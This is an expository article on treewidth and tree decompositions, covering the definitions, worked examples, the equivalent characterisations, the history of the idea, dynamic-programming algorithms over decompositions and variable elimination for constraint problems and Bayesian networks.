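# Treewidth and tree decompositions as a measure of how far a problem can be broken into parts

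## What a tree decomposition is

Some large problems split into parts that can be solved almost separately. Two schools that share one gym can plan their timetables this way, but a single school's timetable is hard to split because all its classes compete for the same rooms and teachers. Treewidth is a number that measures how far a problem can be split. It comes from graph theory, the mathematics of points and the links between them, and is defined using tree decompositions. A tree decomposition arranges a problem's variables into overlapping groups that are connected in the shape of a tree. The smaller the largest group can be kept, the lower the treewidth.

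Treewidth bears on whether a large problem can be divided among bounded-context agents, which are people or language models that can read and write only a limited amount of text while answering one question. One such agent cannot take in the whole problem, but many of them arranged in a tree might solve it, with each working on a small part and passing a short answer upwards. This is called factored cognition. Whether it succeeds depends on the problem as well as the agents, because a short answer is enough only if few facts about one part matter to the rest. Small treewidth is one exact form of that condition, but it is much less clear that it is the only one.

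### Problems as graphs

A graph consists of vertices and edges. Each edge joins two vertices, which are then called neighbours. Many problems ask for values for a set of variables, subject to constraints that each involve a few of them. For example, a problem may ask for frequencies for radio transmitters, where two transmitters that interfere must not get the same frequency. The constraint graph of such a problem has one vertex per variable and an edge between any two variables that occur in the same constraint, so a constraint on three variables contributes a triangle. The graph shows which variables occur together but not how the constraints restrict them, so simple and intricate constraints can have the same graph.

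Choosing the frequencies is NP-hard in general. If an algorithm could do it in polynomial time, meaning time at most a fixed power of the input size, then every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time could also be solved in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers expect that none exists.

But NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs of a given size, and the inputs that people care about often have more structure. Fomin, Lokshtanov and colleagues, in *Parameterized Algorithms*, describe a finer analysis, which expresses the running time in terms of one or more parameters of the input as well as its size. The central notion, due to Rod Downey and Michael Fellows, is fixed-parameter tractability (FPT). Lampis (2016), in *Exact Algorithms*, defines an FPT algorithm as one that always takes at most f(k)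 · n^c steps, where n is the input size, k is the parameter, f is any function, and c is a constant that depends on neither n nor k. The function f may grow very fast, but k may not appear in the exponent of n. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, an algorithm that takes 2^k · n steps needs about a million of them, while one that takes n^k steps needs 10^30.

Not every parameter helps in this way. The obvious way to find k vertices in a graph that are all neighbours of one another is to try every set of k vertices, which takes about n^k steps. Researchers widely assume that no FPT algorithm exists for this problem, an assumption written as FPT ≠ W[1]. By contrast, many NP-hard problems do become fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is treewidth.

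### Bags and width

A tree is a connected graph without cycles. A tree decomposition of a graph G is a tree in which each node carries a set of vertices of G, its bag. (Authors in this field keep the word "node" for the tree and "vertex" for G.) The bags must satisfy these conditions, in the form that Bodlaender (2005), in *Discovering Treewidth*, uses:

- every vertex of G lies in at least one bag;
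- for every edge of G, some bag contains both of its ends;
- for every vertex of G, the nodes whose bags contain it form a connected part of the tree.

The width of a tree decomposition is the number of vertices in its largest bag, minus one. The treewidth of G is the smallest width of any tree decomposition of G. The pathwidth of G is the smallest width among those decompositions whose tree is a path.

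The connectedness requirement means that a vertex appearing in two bags must also appear in every bag on the path between them. Without it, every graph would have width at most 1, because one could give each edge its own bag and string the bags together in any order.

For example, suppose a graph has six vertices, of which b, c and d form a triangle. Vertex a has edges to b and c, vertex e has edges to c and d, and vertex f has edges to b and d. The graph can be drawn as a large triangle with corners a, e and f, divided into four small triangles by the lines joining the midpoints b, c and d of its sides. It has a tree decomposition with the bag {b,c,d} at a central node and the bags {a,b,c}, {c,d,e} and {b,d,f} at three nodes around it. Both ends of each of the nine edges lie together in some bag. Vertex c occurs in {a,b,c}, {b,c,d} and {c,d,e}, which form a connected part of the tree. The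 same holds for b and d, while a, e and f occur once each. The largest bag has three vertices, so the width is 2.

Every graph has a tree decomposition, because a single bag can hold all of its vertices. For a graph on n vertices, this decomposition has width n - 1 and does not break the graph into smaller parts.

### Why separators separate

The vertices that two neighbouring bags share form a separator. In the example, {a,b,c} and {b,c,d} share {b,c}, and every path in the graph from a to d, e or f runs through b or c. To prove this for every tree decomposition, remove the tree edge between two neighbouring nodes, which leaves two smaller trees. Let A be the set of all vertices in the bags of one tree, B the set of all vertices in the bags of the other, and S the set of vertices that the two neighbouring bags share. If a vertex lies in both A and B, the nodes whose bags contain it form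 a connected part of the original tree with nodes on both sides. This part includes both ends of the removed edge, so the vertex lies in S. Now suppose that G had an edge from a vertex u in A but outside S to a vertex v in B but outside S. Some bag contains both u and v. If that bag is on A's side, then v lies in both A and B, and so in S, a contradiction. If it is on B's side, the same argument applies to u. No such edge exists, so every path between A and B passes through S.

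In a constraint graph, this means the two sides no longer affect each other once the separator's variables are fixed. In the example, a affects d, e and f only through b and c.

Every clique, a set of vertices that are all neighbours of one another, lies entirely inside some bag. Suppose a clique W did not. Then the bag of each node t lacks some vertex w of W. The nodes whose bags contain w form a connected part of the tree that avoids t, so they all lie in one direction from t. We can draw an arrow from t to the next node in that direction. Each node has one arrow, but the tree has fewer edges than nodes, so two arrows run along the same edge in opposite directions. The two vertices of W they point to occur only on opposite sides of that edge, so they share no bag. But they are neighbours in G, so the condition on edges requires them to share one.

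The triangle b, c, d must therefore fit into one bag, so no decomposition of the example has width below 2, and the example's treewidth is exactly 2. In a constraint problem, some bag contains all the variables of any given constraint, so whoever works on that bag can check the constraint without information from other bags. But a constraint on all n variables raises the treewidth to n - 1, even if it requires only that their sum be even.

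Removing a few vertices can also split a graph of small treewidth into much smaller pieces. Bodlaender (1998), in *A partial k-arboretum of graphs with bounded treewidth*, records that a graph on n vertices with treewidth k has a set of at most k + 1 vertices whose removal leaves no connected piece with more than (n - k)/2 vertices. In the example, removing b, c and d leaves three single vertices. Removing vertices never raises the treewidth, so each piece can be cut again in the same way. After about twenty rounds, a graph with a million vertices is reduced to single vertices.

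### The treewidth of some familiar graphs

A tree with at least one edge has treewidth 1. After choosing a root, we can give the root a bag containing only itself, give every other vertex a bag containing itself and its parent, and join two bags whenever their vertices are adjacent in the tree. The definition of width includes the "minus one" so that this value is 1.

A cycle has treewidth 2. If its vertices in order are v1 to vn, the bags {v1, v2, v3}, {v1, v3, v4} and so on, arranged in a path, form a decomposition of width 2. Width 1 is impossible because a graph of treewidth k has a vertex with at most k neighbours, and every vertex of a cycle has two. To see why such a vertex exists, take a decomposition of width k and merge bags until none lies inside a neighbouring one. If only one bag is left, every vertex has at most k neighbours. Otherwise, a bag at the end of a branch contains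 a vertex that the adjoining bag lacks. This vertex is in no other bag, so all its neighbours are in the same bag, and there are at most k of them.

A complete graph, in which every two of the n vertices are neighbours, is a single clique. Some bag must therefore contain all n vertices, so the treewidth is n - 1.

Take a grid with m rows and m columns of vertices, where m is at least 2 and edges join vertices that are next to each other in a row or column. Number the vertices down the first column, then down the second, and so on, and let each bag hold m + 1 consecutive vertices. The ends of every edge are at most m apart in this numbering, so these bags, arranged in a row, form a valid decomposition of width m. No decomposition has a smaller width, so the treewidth of the grid is exactly m.

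Having few edges is necessary for low treewidth but not sufficient. A graph with n vertices and treewidth k has at most kn - k(k+1)/2 edges. (The six-vertex example has nine, the most that treewidth 2 allows.) But a 100 by 100 grid has 10,000 vertices and 19,800 edges, fewer than two per vertex, and its treewidth is 100. Each variable in such a problem is adjacent to at most four others, but no small set of variables divides the problem into nearly independent halves.

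Pathwidth is never smaller than treewidth and can be larger, as it is in the example. In a row of bags of width 2, the triangle b, c, d would fill a bag by itself. The triangles a, b, c and c, d, e and b, d, f would each need another bag, so two of them would be on the same side of {b,c,d}. The nearer bag would have to contain both vertices that the farther triangle shares with {b,c,d}, but its own triangle includes only one of them, so it would need a fourth vertex. The pathwidth is therefore at least 3, and the row {a,b,c}, {b,c,d,f}, {c,d,e} achieves it. The gap between pathwidth and treewidth can grow without limit, though slowly. Bodlaender collects results showing that a complete binary tree of depth h has treewidth 1 and pathwidth h/2, rounded up, and that the pathwidth of any graph of treewidth k on n vertices is at most proportional to k log n.

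### Three equivalent definitions

Several quite different procedures lead to the same number, and each is the convenient one for some purpose.

Treewidth can also be defined by removing the vertices one at a time. When a vertex is removed, all its remaining neighbours are joined to one another. The sequence of removals is called an elimination order, and its width is the largest number of neighbours that any vertex has when it is removed. The treewidth is the smallest width of any elimination order. In the example, the order a, e, f, b, c, d has width 2 and adds no edges. Any order that starts with b has width 4, because b has the four neighbours a, c, d and f, and removing it adds the edges ad, af and cf.

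To turn an elimination order into a tree decomposition, each vertex gets a bag containing itself and the neighbours it has when it is removed. This bag is attached to the bag of whichever of those neighbours is removed next. The good order above gives {a,b,c}, {c,d,e}, {b,d,f} and {b,c,d}, followed by {c,d} and {d}, which add nothing because {b,c,d} already contains them. Conversely, a decomposition of width k gives an elimination order by repeatedly removing a vertex that occurs only in one bag at the end of a branch. Such a vertex has at most k neighbours, all in that bag, so the edges added by its removal stay inside the bag and the decomposition remains valid.

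A second definition of treewidth adds edges to the graph until it is chordal, meaning that it has no induced cycle on four or more vertices. An induced cycle is one whose vertices have no edges among them except those of the cycle. Any graph can be made chordal this way, and the treewidth is one less than the size of the largest clique when the edges are chosen to make that clique as small as possible. Joining every two vertices that share a bag of a tree decomposition gives such a chordal graph. The bags still form a valid decomposition of the enlarged graph, so by the fact about cliques its largest clique is exactly as large as the largest bag. The enlarged graph is chordal because a vertex that occurs in only one bag has neighbours that are all joined to one another, so it cannot lie on an induced cycle of four or more vertices, and one can remove it and repeat the argument. Conversely,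 Bodlaender notes that every chordal graph has a tree decomposition whose bags are exactly its maximal cliques, meaning cliques that cannot be extended by another vertex. The six-vertex example is already chordal, and its four triangles are its four bags. A cycle of four vertices becomes chordal when one diagonal is added.

The remaining definition uses a pursuit game, which Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas introduced in *Graph Searching and a Min-Max Theorem for Tree-Width*. A robber stands on a vertex and can run at any speed along the edges, but not through a vertex where a cop stands. The cops travel by helicopter, so they can fly to any vertex. They can always see the robber, but the robber can see where a helicopter is about to land and can run before it does. The cops win if one of them lands on the robber. A graph has treewidth at most k exactly when k + 1 cops can win.

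Three cops win on the example. They land on b, c and d, which traps the robber on a, e or f. If the robber is on a, the cop on d takes off and lands there. Two cops lose, because the robber can stay on the triangle b, c, d and always run to a vertex that neither cop occupies or is heading for. In general, the cops follow a tree decomposition. They occupy a bag and see in which direction the robber is. The cops on the separator in that direction stay in place while the others move into the next bag. The robber's territory shrinks at each step. If the cops cannot see the robber, they have to clear the graph systematically, and they need one more cop than the pathwidth, which makes four for the example.

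The game is valuable because the other half of Seymour and Thomas's theorem describes how a robber escapes. The treewidth equals the largest k for which the graph has a collection of connected subgraphs, every two of which intersect or are adjacent, such that no set of k vertices meets them all. Against k cops, some member of the collection is always free of cops, and the robber can run there from the last one. A decomposition is a short proof that the treewidth is low, and a collection of this kind is a proof that it is high.

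It gives a lower bound for the m × m grid, for example. Removing the bottom row and the rightmost column leaves a grid of m - 1 rows and columns. The collection consists of all the crosses in this smaller grid, each made up of one full row and one full column, together with the bottom row and the rightmost column without its lowest vertex. Every two of these subgraphs intersect or are adjacent. A set that meets every cross needs at least m - 1 vertices, because a smaller one misses some row and some column. It needs one more vertex for the bottom row and another for the rightmost column. So no set of m vertices meets the whole collection, and the treewidth is at least m.

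### Where the notion came from

Treewidth has several definitions because several people arrived at the idea separately. *Treewidth Parameterized by Feedback Vertex Number* (2025) traces it to Umberto Bertelè and Francesco Brioschi, who worked in the early 1970s on dynamic programming, the technique of solving a problem in stages and keeping only the results that later stages need. The technique is usually applied to problems whose stages follow one another in a line. In their 1972 book, Bertelè and Brioschi found that problems without such a line stay manageable when their dimension, the smallest width of an elimination order, is small. Nobody proved that the dimension equals treewidth until about fifteen years later.

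Rudolf Halin reached the same quantity in 1976 from pure graph theory, while studying numerical measures of graphs that obey certain common rules. According to the timeline in Sau's *Introduction to treewidth* (2021), Stefan Arnborg and Andrzej Proskurowski reached it in 1984 through partial k-trees. One builds a partial k-tree by starting with a clique of k vertices, repeatedly attaching a new vertex to k vertices that already form a clique, and finally deleting any number of edges.

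The name and most of the theory come from Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour, who needed tree decompositions in the 1980s for their long series of papers on graph minors. A minor of a graph is what remains after deleting vertices or edges and shrinking edges to single points. These operations never increase the treewidth. Robertson and Seymour proved that every infinite sequence of graphs contains one that is a minor of a later one, using tree decompositions as one of their main tools.

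*Four short stories on surprising algorithmic uses of treewidth* (2020) takes these independent discoveries as a sign that the notion is natural, and calls it a good formalization of splitting a problem recursively along small separators. That seems right, because the discoverers started with such different goals. Bertelè and Brioschi wanted to optimise, while Halin, like Robertson and Seymour, wanted to understand the structure of graphs.

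## Solving graph problems bag by bag

Fixing the values on a separator makes the two sides of a graph independent. An algorithm can therefore solve each side separately, once for every way of fixing the separator, and then combine the results that agree on the separator. Dynamic programming over a tree decomposition does this at every separator, from the leaves of the tree up to a root.

The method is easiest to see in the maximum independent set problem. A set of vertices is independent if no two of them are neighbours, and the task is to find the largest such set. The problem is NP-hard on general graphs but easy on trees.

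### Two numbers per vertex

Marx (2009), in *Structural complexity of CSPs*, illustrates the tree case with an office party. Each colleague has a weight for the fun they would add, and the organiser wants the highest total weight without inviting anyone together with their direct boss. The company hierarchy is a tree, so the task is to find a maximum-weight independent set in a tree.

For each person v, let A(v) be the best total for the branch consisting of v and everyone below v, and let B(v) be the best total for that branch if v stays away. If v stays away, each direct subordinate's branch can reach its best total, so B(v) is the sum of the direct subordinates' A values. If v comes, the direct subordinates must all stay away, so the best total is v's weight plus the sum of their B values. A(v) is the larger of these two totals.

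Suppose the boss has weight 6 and two direct subordinates, x with weight 4 and y with weight 5, and that x has two assistants with weights 3 and 2. For x, B is 3 + 2 = 5, and A is also 5, because inviting x instead of the assistants would give only 4. For y, B is 0 and A is 5. The best total is 5 + 5 = 10 without the boss and 6 + 5 + 0 = 11 with the boss, so the best party is the boss and the two assistants. The boss's calculation uses only two numbers from the branch under x, however many people that branch contains.

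### From vertices to bags

A bag in a tree decomposition separates part of the graph from the rest, just as a single vertex in a tree cuts off the branch below it. Any node can serve as the root. Each node t then defines a part of the graph, formed by all vertices in the bags at t and below. Only vertices in the bag of t can have neighbours outside this part.

The table at t has one entry T(S) for each subset S of the bag. This entry is the size of the largest independent set in the part below t that contains every vertex of S and no other vertex of the bag. If S contains two neighbours, no such set exists and the entry is −∞. On a tree, the two cases "v comes" and "v stays away" correspond to the entries of this table.

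The rules for filling in the tables are simplest when neighbouring bags differ by at most one vertex. Kloks introduced decompositions of this form, known as nice tree decompositions. In *Fast Dynamic Programming on Graph Decompositions*, van Rooij, Bodlaender and colleagues (2018) note that any decomposition with O(n) nodes can be converted in linear time into a nice one with O(n) nodes, without raising the width. A nice tree decomposition has four kinds of node. In the rules for these nodes, C denotes the table of a node's only child, and L and R denote the tables of a node's two children.

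- A leaf has an empty bag, and T(∅) = 0.
- An introduce node adds a vertex v to its child's bag. If S does not contain v, then T(S) = C(S). If S contains v and none of v's neighbours, then T(S) = C(S without v) + 1. Otherwise T(S) = −∞.
- A forget node drops a vertex v from its child's bag, and T(S) is the larger of C(S) and C(S with v).
- A join node has two children with the same bag as its own, and T(S) = L(S) + R(S) − |S|, because both children have counted the vertices of S.

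The introduce step compares v only with the other vertices in the bag. This is enough because the two endpoints of every edge must share a bag, and v shares no bag with a vertex the algorithm has already forgotten. The algorithm adds forget nodes above the root bag until the bag is empty, so the last table has a single entry, which is the answer. To find the set itself, the algorithm goes back down the tree through the entries that produced the maximum.

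### The six-vertex example

The graph from the previous section has a triangle b, c, d. Vertex a is adjacent to b and c, e to c and d, and f to b and d. We use the bag {b,c,d} as the root.

At the bag {a,b,c}, the table has 0 for the empty set, 1 for each single vertex and −∞ for everything larger, since the three vertices form a triangle. Forgetting a leaves 1 for ∅, 1 for {b}, 1 for {c} and −∞ for {b,c}. It is convenient to subtract b and c here because they will be counted at the root. *Fast Algorithms for Join Operations on Tree Decompositions* (van Rooij, 2020) leaves the bag's own vertices out of the tables for the same reason. The message over (b,c) is then 1 if the set contains neither vertex, 0 if it contains one and −∞ if it contains both. By symmetry, the bags of e and f send the same message over (c,d) and (b,d).

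The root adds up its own vertices and the three messages:

| Chosen from b, c, d | Own vertices | From a's bag | From e's bag | From f's bag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The other four subsets contain two neighbours and get −∞. The answer is 3, and going back down the tree gives the set {a,e,f}.

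Counting 3-colourings, which give each vertex one of three colours so that neighbours differ, needs only a change of arithmetic. The message over (b,c) now has nine entries, one for each pair of colours, and each entry is the number of ways to colour a. The entry is 1 if b and c have different colours, since one colour is left for a, and 0 if they have the same colour, since b and c are neighbours. The root multiplies the three messages instead of adding them, and sums over colourings instead of taking a maximum. Of the 27 ways to colour b, c and d, six use three different colours, and each contributes 1 × 1 × 1, so the graph has six 3-colourings. With q colours, each message entry is q − 2 when the two colours differ, so the count is q(q − 1)(q − 2)^4, which is 192 for four colours.

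To decide whether a colouring exists, each entry needs to store only a yes or no. Lampis (2026), in *k-Sum Hardness Implies tw-SETH*, describes this as a boundary sweeping across the graph. For each colouring of the boundary, the algorithm stores only whether that colouring extends to the part already swept.

### Why the method is correct, and what it costs

The part of the graph below a node can have many independent sets, but for each subset S of the node's bag, the table stores only the size of the largest one whose vertices in the bag are exactly S. Van Rooij gives the general reason why this is safe. Two partial solutions are equivalent if everything that completes one also completes the other, and the algorithm needs only the best solution from each equivalence class.

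For independent sets, the classes are the subsets S of the bag. Suppose a largest independent set I of the whole graph meets the bag of t in S, and let J be the best partial solution below t that also meets the bag in S. We can replace the part of I below t with J, which is at least as large. The new set is still independent, because any edge from J to the rest of the graph must start in the bag, where J and I agree. The algorithm therefore needs to store only J for S.

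Marx views this another way, treating each bag as a single variable whose values are the partial solutions on that bag, and requiring neighbouring bags to agree on the vertices they share. The constraints between these variables form a tree. Because the bags containing any one vertex are connected in that tree, no vertex can get two different values.

The table for a bag of k + 1 vertices has one entry for each of its 2^(k+1) subsets, and each entry takes a few lookups and at most k checks for neighbours. The decomposition has O(n) nodes, so the total time is 2^k · n times a small power of k. Ziobro and Pilipczuk (2018) give the same bound in *Finding Hamiltonian Cycle in Graphs of Bounded Treewidth*. As Bodlaender (2006) notes in *Treewidth*, the time for one table depends on the size of the bag, not the size of the graph, so for any fixed k the running time is linear in n. With k = 10 and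 a million vertices, the algorithm fills in several billion entries, whereas trying every set of vertices would require checking 2^1,000,000 sets.

### When a vertex has more than two states

The base of the exponential is 2 because each vertex in the bag is either in the set or not. In q-colouring, each vertex can have any of q colours, so a table has q^(k+1) entries and the running time is q^k times a polynomial. The join step is fast in both problems because each entry combines only with the entry for the same choice in the other child's table.

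Dominating set is the harder problem of finding the smallest set D such that every vertex is in D or has a neighbour in D. The states "in" and "out" are not enough, because a vertex of the bag that lacks a neighbour in D may still get one higher up in the tree. The obvious table uses three states: in D, out of D and dominated, or out of D and not yet dominated. When the algorithm forgets a vertex, it discards the entries where that vertex is undominated.

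That gives 3^(k+1) entries, but the join takes more steps. A vertex outside D is dominated after the join if it had a neighbour in D on the left, on the right or on both sides, so three combinations produce this state. The other two states come from one combination each. This makes five combinations per vertex, so the join takes about 5^k steps. Alber and Niedermeier reduced this to 4^k by replacing "not yet dominated" with a state meaning "dominated or not".

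van Rooij and colleagues reached 3^k by keeping "not yet dominated" and "dominated or not", and dropping "already dominated". Each state now combines only with itself. A vertex is undominated after the join exactly if it was undominated on both sides, and "dominated or not" imposes no condition on either side. With a bag of 11 vertices, the number of combinations falls from about 49 million to 177,147.

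None of these states specifies that a vertex is dominated. Counting the partial solutions of each size, instead of storing only the smallest size, solves this problem. If there are seven partial solutions of size 4 in which v may or may not be dominated, and three of them leave it undominated, then the other four dominate it. This subtraction does not work with minimum sizes. If the smallest partial solution overall has four vertices, and so does the smallest one that leaves v undominated, the smallest one that dominates v could have four vertices or more.

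Counting solutions of every size separately multiplies the running time by a polynomial in n, but van Rooij and colleagues avoid most of this increase. Adding the whole bag to the smallest partial solution adds at most k + 1 vertices, and the resulting set dominates every vertex that a larger partial solution could. The algorithm can therefore ignore partial solutions with over k + 1 more vertices than the smallest.

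The same idea extends to problems in which a vertex must have a particular number of chosen neighbours, such as finding a subgraph in which every vertex has exactly p neighbours. The state of a vertex then includes how many it has so far, and a join adds the numbers from the two sides. Trying all pairs of states is slow, so van Rooij applies a Fourier transform to both tables, multiplies them entry by entry and transforms the product back. The transform turns a sum over all pairs with a given total into a simple product. With s states per vertex, the time is about s^k times a polynomial, so the join takes little more time than writing down the table. A method that fills in such a table cannot be much faster. The later discussion of lower bounds considers whether a different method could be.

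### Problems that ask for one connected piece

A Hamiltonian cycle visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its start. Checking the selected edges at each vertex is not enough to tell whether they form such a cycle, because every vertex has two selected edges in a Hamiltonian cycle but also in two separate triangles.

A partial solution for the part below a node is a collection of disjoint paths that begin and end in the bag. The table has to record whether each bag vertex has zero, one or two selected edges so far. It also seems to need to record which endpoints belong to the same path. Suppose the paths below a bag have endpoints 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the paths on the other side connect 1 to 2 and 3 to 4. If the paths below make the same connections, the result is two cycles, but if they connect 1 to 3 and 2 to 4, the result is a single cycle.

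For p endpoints there are (p − 1)(p − 3) ··· 3 · 1 pairings, which is 3 for four endpoints, 945 for ten and about 655 million for twenty. The naive algorithm therefore takes k^O(k) steps (k to a power proportional to k) times a polynomial. No two pairings of four or more endpoints are equivalent in van Rooij's sense. Suppose one pairing connects u to v and another does not. If the other side also connects u to v, the first pairing closes a small cycle, while the second can form a single large cycle with a suitable choice of the other paths. For this reason most researchers expected the factor k^O(k) to be unavoidable.

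Cygan, Nederlof and colleagues (2011) showed in *Solving connectivity problems parameterized by treewidth in single exponential time* that it was not. Their method, Cut and Count, drops the requirement that the solution be connected and makes the disconnected candidates cancel out. For Hamiltonian cycles, a candidate is any set of edges with exactly two at every vertex, so it consists of one or more disjoint cycles. The method labels each cycle "left" or "right", except that the cycle through one fixed vertex is always "left". A candidate with c cycles then has 2^(c−1) labellings, which is 1 for a Hamiltonian cycle and even for any other candidate. The total number of labelled candidates is therefore odd exactly when the number of Hamiltonian cycles is odd.

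Labels are easy to check locally because both ends of a selected edge must have the same label. Each vertex in the bag has no selected edge yet, one selected edge on the left, one on the right, or two. These four states replace the pairings, and with a fast join the running time is 4^k times a polynomial.

A graph with an even number of Hamiltonian cycles would still give an even total. To avoid this, the algorithm gives each of the m edges a random weight from 1 to 2m and counts separately for each total weight. If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, then with probability at least 1/2 exactly one such cycle has the lowest weight, and the count for that weight is odd. If it has none, every count is even. The algorithm can therefore miss a cycle but never reports one that doesn't exist, and the probability that twenty independent runs all miss an existing cycle is below one in a million. Three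 states per vertex suffice for the Steiner tree problem, which asks for a small connected set of vertices that contains certain given ones. Cygan and colleagues could not make the method work for problems that ask for many separate pieces, such as packing as many disjoint cycles as possible into a graph.

Bodlaender, Cygan and colleagues (2012), in *Solving weighted and counting variants of connectivity problems parameterized by treewidth deterministically*, found a way to avoid the randomness. Their rank-based method keeps the pairings but throws most of them away. Although no two pairings are equivalent, one pairing can be redundant when several others are present. Consider again four endpoints, with one row for each pairing below the bag, one column for each pairing on the other side, and a 1 wherever the two together form a single cycle:

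| | 12, 34 | 13, 24 | 14, 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 34 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 13, 24 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 14, 23 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Modulo 2, the last row is the sum of the other two, so wherever it has a 1, at least one of the others does too. If the table contains the first two pairings, any continuation that completes the third also completes one of them, and the algorithm can discard the third. In general, it needs to keep only as many pairings as the rank of this matrix, which is the largest number of rows such that none is a sum of others. It finds these pairings by Gaussian elimination. Bodlaender and colleagues bound the rank by a single exponential in the number of endpoints, and Cygan, Kratsch and Nederlof later lowered the bound for pairings to 2^(p/2 − 1), where p is the number of endpoints. For twenty endpoints, that is 512 pairings instead of 655 million.

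If the edges have weights, the algorithm gives priority to the pairings with the lowest weight and still finds an optimal tour. Its running time has a somewhat larger exponential base than that of Cut and Count. A separate technique based on determinants counts the Hamiltonian cycles exactly in single-exponential time.

These improvements matter less in practice than the formulas suggest. Ziobro and Pilipczuk ran the methods on 623 graphs with decompositions of width at most 8. Cut and Count failed to finish within ten minutes on 124 of them. The naive method solved all 623 in a total of about 11,500 seconds, the original rank-based method in 13,700 and the version with the better bound in 10,300. The naive method does well because it stores only the pairings that actually occur, which are often few. On graphs they built to produce many partial solutions, with widths of 15 to 20, the rank-based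 method with the better bound was clearly faster, taking 64 seconds on one graph where the naive method took 372. But a general travelling-salesman solver that used no tree decomposition took about one second on the same graph. That solver did worse on the 623 narrower graphs, finishing only 188 within the time limit.

### Memory

All these algorithms store tables whose size is exponential in k, and memory often runs out before time does. At four bytes per entry, a single table for a bag of k + 1 vertices can need this much:

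| k | Independent set, entries | Memory | Dominating set, entries | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,048 | 8 kilobytes | 177,147 | 0.7 megabytes |
| 20 | 2.1 million | 8 megabytes | 10.5 billion | 42 gigabytes |
| 40 | 2.2 trillion | 9 terabytes | 3.6 × 10^19 | 146 exabytes |

At k = 10 any computer can solve both problems easily. At k = 20 a laptop can handle independent set, but dominating set needs a large server. At k = 40 a single table for independent set takes up much of a large hard disk, and dominating set is infeasible. These are worst cases, since a program can leave out the entries equal to −∞. In the six-vertex example, those entries make up half of the root's table.

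People or language models that pass written tables to one another would reach their limit at a much smaller k. At 500 numbers to a page, the table for independent set takes about four pages at k = 10, four thousand at k = 20 and four billion at k = 40.

An algorithm can discard a child's table once it has computed the parent's, but this reduces only the number of tables, not their size. Researchers widely believe that dynamic programming on tree decompositions requires exponential space, according to *Solving connectivity problems parameterized by treedepth in single-exponential time and polynomial space* (2020). An algorithm that recomputes entries instead of storing them can use far less memory but usually takes longer.

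## Constraint satisfaction and probabilistic inference by eliminating variables

The same steps found the largest independent set and counted the 3-colourings of the six-vertex graph, using different arithmetic for each. With suitable arithmetic, they can also compute probabilities and decide whether a set of constraints has a solution. We can carry them out by removing the variables one at a time and replacing each with a table of its effect on its neighbours, without first finding a tree decomposition.

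### Problems made of small tables

Dechter and Pearl (1988) define a constraint satisfaction problem as a set of n variables, a domain of possible values for each, and constraints that each list the allowed combinations of values for some of the variables. A solution gives every variable a value so that all the constraints hold. In graph colouring, for example, each edge has a constraint that lists all pairs of different colours. Any constraint can be written as a table with 1 for each allowed combination and 0 for each forbidden one. The product of all the tables is then 1 for a solution and 0 for any other assignment of values.

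A Bayesian network describes a probability distribution over a set of variables. Arrows connect the variables without forming a directed cycle, and a variable's parents are those with arrows into it. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. If rain and a sprinkler can each make the grass wet, the network has one table for rain, one for the sprinkler, and one for wet grass given each of the four combinations of rain and sprinkler. The probability of a complete assignment is the product of the matching entry from each table.

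Both kinds of problem therefore describe one huge table as a product of small ones. With n variables that take d values each, the huge table has d^n entries. For 80 variables with ten values each, this is 10^80, which Højsgaard compares to the number of atoms in the universe (*Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks*, 2015).

For a Bayesian network, the constraint graph joins each variable to its parents and the parents to one another, since they all appear in the same conditional probability table. Statisticians call this the moral graph because it "marries" the parents.

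### Removing a variable

We eliminate a variable x by multiplying together all the tables that mention x, then adding up the entries that differ only in the value of x. The result is a new table over the neighbours of x, which replaces the tables that were multiplied.

Suppose the tables are f(w,y), g(x,y) and h(x,z), and we want the sum of their product over all values of x. Since f does not mention x, it is a common factor of every term:

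Σₓ f(w,y) · g(x,y) · h(x,z) = f(w,y) · Σₓ g(x,y) · h(x,z)

This is the distributive law, ab + ac = a(b + c). The remaining sum depends only on y and z, so it is a table over those two variables. This table adds an edge between y and z in the constraint graph, just as removing a vertex in an elimination order joins its neighbours.

Other pairs of operations obey the same law. For instance, a + max(b,c) equals max(a + b, a + c), and "a and (b or c)" is equivalent to "(a and b) or (a and c)". The procedure therefore answers several different questions:

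| Question | Combine tables with | Remove a variable with |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a solution? | and | or |
| How many solutions are there? | product | sum |
| How probable is an observation? | product | sum |
| What is the most probable assignment? | product | maximum |
| What is the highest total score? | sum | maximum |

Product and maximum obey the law only if no number is negative, which is always true of probabilities.

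In *Bucket elimination* (Dechter, 2013, first published in 1996), every variable has a bucket, and each table goes into the bucket of whichever of its variables comes first in the elimination order. The algorithm processes the buckets in that order and puts each new table into the bucket of its next variable in the order. If the goal is to find a best assignment, a pass through the buckets in reverse recovers it.

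The version of this method that uses "and" and "or" is older than treewidth. Dechter identifies it as the core of the satisfiability algorithm that Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam published in 1960. Their algorithm takes two clauses such as "p or q" and "r or not q" and replaces them with "p or r". Some value of q satisfies both original clauses exactly when p or r is true, so removing q doesn't change which values of p and r are allowed. *The Sum-Product Algorithm* describes the "and"/"or" version as a classical algorithm in databases too.

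### The cost, and how a bad order raises it

If x has k neighbours when it is eliminated, the combined table covers k + 1 variables and has d^(k+1) entries, and the new table has d^k entries. Each table, original or new, enters exactly one combination. With m original tables there are at most m + n tables, so an order of width k needs at most (m + n) · d^(k+1) multiplications. In a Bayesian network m equals n, and the total number of multiplications is about n · d^(k+1). The best order has width equal to the treewidth.

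A bad elimination order can take far more time and memory than the best one. Suppose thirty yes/no symptoms all depend only on one yes/no disease. The constraint graph is a star with the disease at the centre, and its treewidth is 1. If we remove the symptoms first, each has a single neighbour, and the thirty combined tables have four entries each. If we remove the disease first, all thirty symptoms become neighbours of one another, and the new table has 2^30 entries, over a billion. Both orders give the same answer, but the second loses the independence that made the problem easy. Finding the best order is easy for a star but NP-hard in general.

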